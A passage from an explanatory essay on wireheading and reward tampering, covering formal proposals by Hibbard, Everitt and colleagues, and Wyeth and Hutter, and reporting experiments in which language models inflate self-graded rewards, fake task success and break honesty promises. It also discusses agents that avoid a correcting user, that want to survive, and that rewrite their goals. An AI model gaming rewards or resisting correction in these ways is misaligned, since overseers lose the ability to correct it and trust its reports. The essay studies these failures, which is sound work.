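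If P(U | h) takes into account that a leading question always gets this answer, the odds stay even. Making graphite is then worth only 0.45, and the AI prefers the neutral question. The designer therefore has to correctly describe how the evidence is produced, including how the agent might distort it. Armstrong also presents an "indifferent" agent that avoids the problem.

Bill Hibbard's proposal in *Model-based Utility Functions* is to apply the utility function to the agent's learned model of the world. The utility of a history h is

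u(h) = Σ P(z | h) · u(h, z), summed over all histories z of the model's hidden states.

In one of his examples, the agent can observe a bit that keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new random value. The agent gets 1 point whenever it guesses the next value correctly. If it watches the bit, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, averaging 0.875 points per step. If it replaces its observations with invented ones, it loses track of the bit and averages 0.5. It leaves its sensors alone because its utility depends on having accurate beliefs.

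Hibbard shows this for two examples but doesn't prove it for agents in general. He also notes that in a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe anything. Such an agent gains nothing from faking its observations or from keeping its camera clean. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) supports the main result that an agent whose utility depends only on the inner state of the world has no incentive to delude itself. It treats it as a separate problem when an agent shifts the evidence towards a utility function that is easier to satisfy.

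The agent's model also has to be accurate. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard replies that an inaccurate model causes much simpler failures than wireheading, such as when someone mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and may shoot himself. This is a fair reply about gross errors, but a model can predict everything well and still contain no structure that clearly matches "diamond", which is the ontological crisis again.

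### Two kinds of reward tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between tampering with the reward function, the rule that turns information into a reward, and tampering with the information the rule receives. The paper illustrates both with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its designer wants diamonds in a goal area, so the intended reward is the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks.

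Causal influence diagrams show which incentives an agent could have. Arrows run from causes to effects, and the agent's decisions and rewards have their own symbols. An agent can have an incentive to influence something as a means to reward only if a path of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward. For an ordinary reinforcement learner, one such path runs from its action to its future reward function to its future reward. A path shows that the incentive is possible, but not that the agent has it.

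In the version with a modifiable reward function, two switches determine whether rocks and diamonds add to or subtract from the agent's reward. The switches start in the wrong position, so the agent gets rewards for rocks and not for diamonds. Visiting the user corrects them. An ordinary reinforcement learner sets both switches to positive and collects both rocks and diamonds.

One remedy is to have the agent judge future states by its current reward function. If R(S, Θ) is the reward for state S under reward function Θ, an agent at time k maximizes

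Σ R(Sₜ, Θₖ) instead of Σ R(Sₜ, Θₜ), summed over future times t.

Flipping a switch no longer makes the future look better. But an agent that foresees how a correction would change its later behavior avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that plans as if its reward function would never change doesn't avoid the user, so the user corrects it and it collects diamonds as intended.

Another remedy is to treat the intended reward function as an unknown fact that the agent learns about from the user. This agent visits the user as soon as it can. As in Dewey's proposal, the designer has to specify how the user's feedback relates to what the user wants. The agent could instead maximize the reward function that the user would have chosen if the agent had followed some fixed, safe policy, such as going to the user and staying there. It then gains nothing by manipulating the user, because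 its actual behavior doesn't affect what would have happened under the safe policy.

In the version with modifiable inputs, the agent sees only four squares at a time and can stick little pictures of diamonds on its camera lens. An ordinary reinforcement learner covers all four squares with fake diamonds and walks to the goal area. Everitt and colleagues consider two remedies:

- The reward can depend on the whole history, which includes the steps the agent took to get the pictures. In the extreme case, the designer rewards only one sequence of actions that is known to work, but then she might as well program that sequence directly.
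- The reward can depend on the agent's beliefs, as Hibbard suggested. An agent that put the pictures there knows that they are pictures. The reward function must interpret the beliefs correctly, however. If one model writes 90% confidence in a diamond as (0.9, 0.1) and a retrained model writes it as (0.1, 0.9), the same reward function will encourage the opposite behavior.

Recent experiments have found related behavior in language models. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained two small models for 500 rounds, using each model's grade for its own answer as its reward. When one of them wrote summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95 while the measured quality stayed near 0.05. With an outside measure as the reward, quality reached about 0.20. When the model graded itself but the grade didn't affect its reward, it still overrated its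 summaries by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grade was the reward. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested models in a grid world where an agent can make dry tomatoes look watered. GPT-5-mini got an apparent reward of 13.26 and a true one of 3.41, though the prompt hadn't told it the goal. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an earlier experiment in which models trained on increasingly gameable tasks went on to rewrite their own reward functions, but in fewer than 1% of cases. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models seek reward, rather than whether they tamper with it. The researchers trained a late version of OpenAI's o3, from a run without safety training, on documents about what its grader rewards.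 The model broke a promise to be honest 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% when they said it rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. All these experiments test trained models, whose goals researchers have to infer from behavior, rather than agents with an explicit loss.

### Which shortcuts each agent would take

Suppose a designer wants diamonds and can build an agent that values rewards, observations, modelled physical states or computations. The table shows whether each of four shortcuts would improve the agent's score by its own standards. The last row is an inference from Kosoy and Appel's definitions.

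| What the agent values | Edit the reward register | Fake the camera image | Run a full simulation of a diamond | Change its own loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Yes | Yes, if the reward depends on the image | No | Yes, if the new rule pays more |
| Observations | No | Yes | No, a picture is enough | No |
| Modelled physical states | No | No | No, if the definition of "diamond" excludes simulations | No |
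| Computations | No | No | Yes | No |

The reward register is the piece of memory that holds the agent's latest reward. Only the first agent cares what number is in it, because the register isn't an input to the other three agents' losses. A physicalist agent could write any number there without causing the universe to run the program that defines diamonds.

Faking the camera image helps the reward agent if a program calculates its reward from the image, though editing the register would be quicker. It also helps the agent that values observations, unless that agent's loss also depends on its actions and the designer thought to penalize faking the image. The agent that values physical states would only make its own beliefs less accurate by faking the image.

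A faked image can even increase the physicalist agent's loss. Suppose the agent uses Kosoy and Appel's recipe for hidden states, runs for ten days, and has a loss equal to the share of days on which its press holds no diamond. If it works honestly, it makes a diamond on the fifth day, for a loss of 0.4. If it instead tapes a photograph of a diamond over its lens on the first morning, it sees a diamond while the carbon goes through states that should look like graphite. No history matches both the images and the transitions that the universe runs, so the recipe counts all ten days as the worst case, and the loss is 1.

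A full simulation changes this result. The agent could have a computer run the press's transition program with purer carbon, so that a simulated diamond forms on the second day, and show its camera the matching images. This history meets all the recipe's conditions, and the loss falls to 0.1.

The other agents have no reason to run the simulation. The reward agent gets no reward for it unless the reward function counts simulated diamonds. The agent that values observations needs only the picture. The agent that values physical states knows that the computer contains no carbon atoms bonded to four others. If that agent's designer used a looser definition, such as "whatever behaves like a diamond", a simulated diamond might qualify.

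An ordinary reinforcement learner would change its own reward function because it maximizes future rewards, whatever rule produces them. The other three agents evaluate a change using their current loss. Hibbard proves that an agent of this kind never replaces its utility function if it makes only changes that are strict improvements. A successor with different goals can't score higher on the current utility function, because the agent already picks the best available action. A selfish physicalist agent has another reason not to rewrite its code. The universe would stop running the original program, and the agent's loss counts the missing days as the worst case.

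Hibbard's proof assumes that nothing in the environment can read or change the agent's program. Everitt and colleagues make a similar assumption and point out that without it, an agent might change its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. Suppose a diamond maximizer expects to make 100 diamonds. A stranger who can inspect its code offers it 1,000 if it first rewrites its loss so that it also cares about his garden. The agent accepts if it expects its successor to end up with more than 100 diamonds. This exception matters for physicalist agents because their code is part of the universe they reason about.

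### When the loss is wrong

An agent that protects its loss also protects any mistakes in it. The agent that avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks does this, and a physicalist agent whose loss refers to the wrong program would also have a motive to protect its loss.

Suppose a programmer can't write down the physics of diamonds, so she uses an image classifier. The loss is 0 if the universe runs the classifier on some image and it outputs "diamond", and 1 otherwise. The agent can get a loss of 0 by running the classifier once on a photograph of a diamond, without faking its camera's input. The table's "No" for faked images therefore holds only if the loss refers to the physics of diamonds rather than to a program that recognizes them.

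A loss over computations also gives no protection if the agent learns it from data that someone can corrupt. An AI that assumes its operator's answers are correct has the same incentive to ask leading questions whether the answers determine a reward function or a program. In Kosoy's proposal for learning a user's loss, the AI avoids this by inferring what the user wanted before the AI had any influence. This has much the same purpose as asking what the user would have chosen under a safe policy. But the AI still has to reconstruct the past from present evidence, which other people could forge.

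### How the agents score death

An agent that wireheads may still be harmful. Ring and Orseau also consider agents whose code is part of the environment and can be overwritten by it. A reinforcement learner with a delusion box can give itself the maximum reward as long as its code stays intact. In a simple case, where the only alternative to its code is a program that always sets the reward to 0, they argue that its best policy is the same as that of an agent that wants only to survive.

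How strongly an agent wants to survive depends on how it scores the time after its death. Wyeth and Hutter show that this choice arises once AIXI has a general utility function. Some of AIXI's hypotheses stop making predictions after a certain history, so the probabilities of what comes next add up to less than 1. One can interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, or as ignorance about what happens next.

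They give an example in which action 1 pays a reward of 1 and action 2 pays a reward of 2, but each use of action 2 has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Rewards at step t count with weight 2⁻ᵗ. Always choosing action 1 is worth ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, which is 1. Under always choosing action 2, the agent is still there to collect its reward at step t with probability 2⁻ᵗ. If the missing probability means death, this policy is worth

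Σ 2⁻ᵗ · 2⁻ᵗ · 2 = 2/3,

so the agent plays it safe.

If the missing probability means ignorance, Wyeth and Hutter consider an agent that assumes the worst continuation, as an infra-Bayesian agent would. The lowest possible reward here is 1, so the agent counts every missing reward as 1. The risky policy is then worth

Σ 2⁻ᵗ · (2⁻ᵗ · 2 + (1 − 2⁻ᵗ) · 1) = 4/3,

and the agent prefers it to the safe one.

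The two interpretations agree if the lowest possible reward is 0, because the worst continuation then gives a reward of 0, just as death does. If all rewards are negative, the agent would prefer the interaction to end under the death interpretation, since 0 is better than any reward it could receive, but not under the worst-case rule. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability usually corresponds to a chance of death, and add that ignorance doesn't in itself justify pessimism.

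Kosoy and Appel's selfish loss also assumes the worst case for missing days. But their theory can represent death without missing probability, because a hypothesis can describe a universe that stops running the agent's code after a certain day. With the conservative bridge transform, the designer can then choose how the agent scores that outcome.

### Is accepting a simulation wireheading?

There is a good case that a diamond maximizer that simulates diamonds isn't wireheading. It doesn't touch a reward signal or deceive its sensors, and it has no false beliefs about what it has made. Its loss refers to a program, and the universe runs that program. Africa and Ting reserve "wireheading" for interference with the measurement process. If the measurement works as designed but captures the goal badly, they use the broader term "reward hacking". By this definition, simulating diamonds is at most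 reward hacking.

The opposing argument is that the designer still doesn't get what she wanted. If she hoped for diamond drill bits, she gets a warehouse of servers instead, even though the agent never touched its sensors. Ring and Orseau intended the delusion box as a model of any shortcut that gives an agent high utility in a way its designers didn't want, and the servers fit that description. Self-simulation fits it even better, because a selfish agent that runs its own code through an invented, pleasant life chooses its copy's observations much as an agent with a delusion box chooses its own. The selfish agent has to compute the whole life, whereas a reinforcement learner only has to fake its reward signal, but both can neglect the world outside.

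The first view fits the diamond case better, because the remedies for tampering don't help there. The physicalist agent already judges the future by its current loss and bases that loss on its beliefs about the world, yet it still simulates diamonds. The fault is in what the loss refers to, though a designer who shares Kosoy's view of simulations may not consider it a fault.

For a designer who wants real diamonds, simulated diamonds are a harder problem to fix than ordinary reward hacking. She can usually deal with a badly specified goal by specifying it more carefully, but no loss over computations can exclude a complete simulation. A loss over physical states can exclude one, but it brings back the problem of ontological crises.
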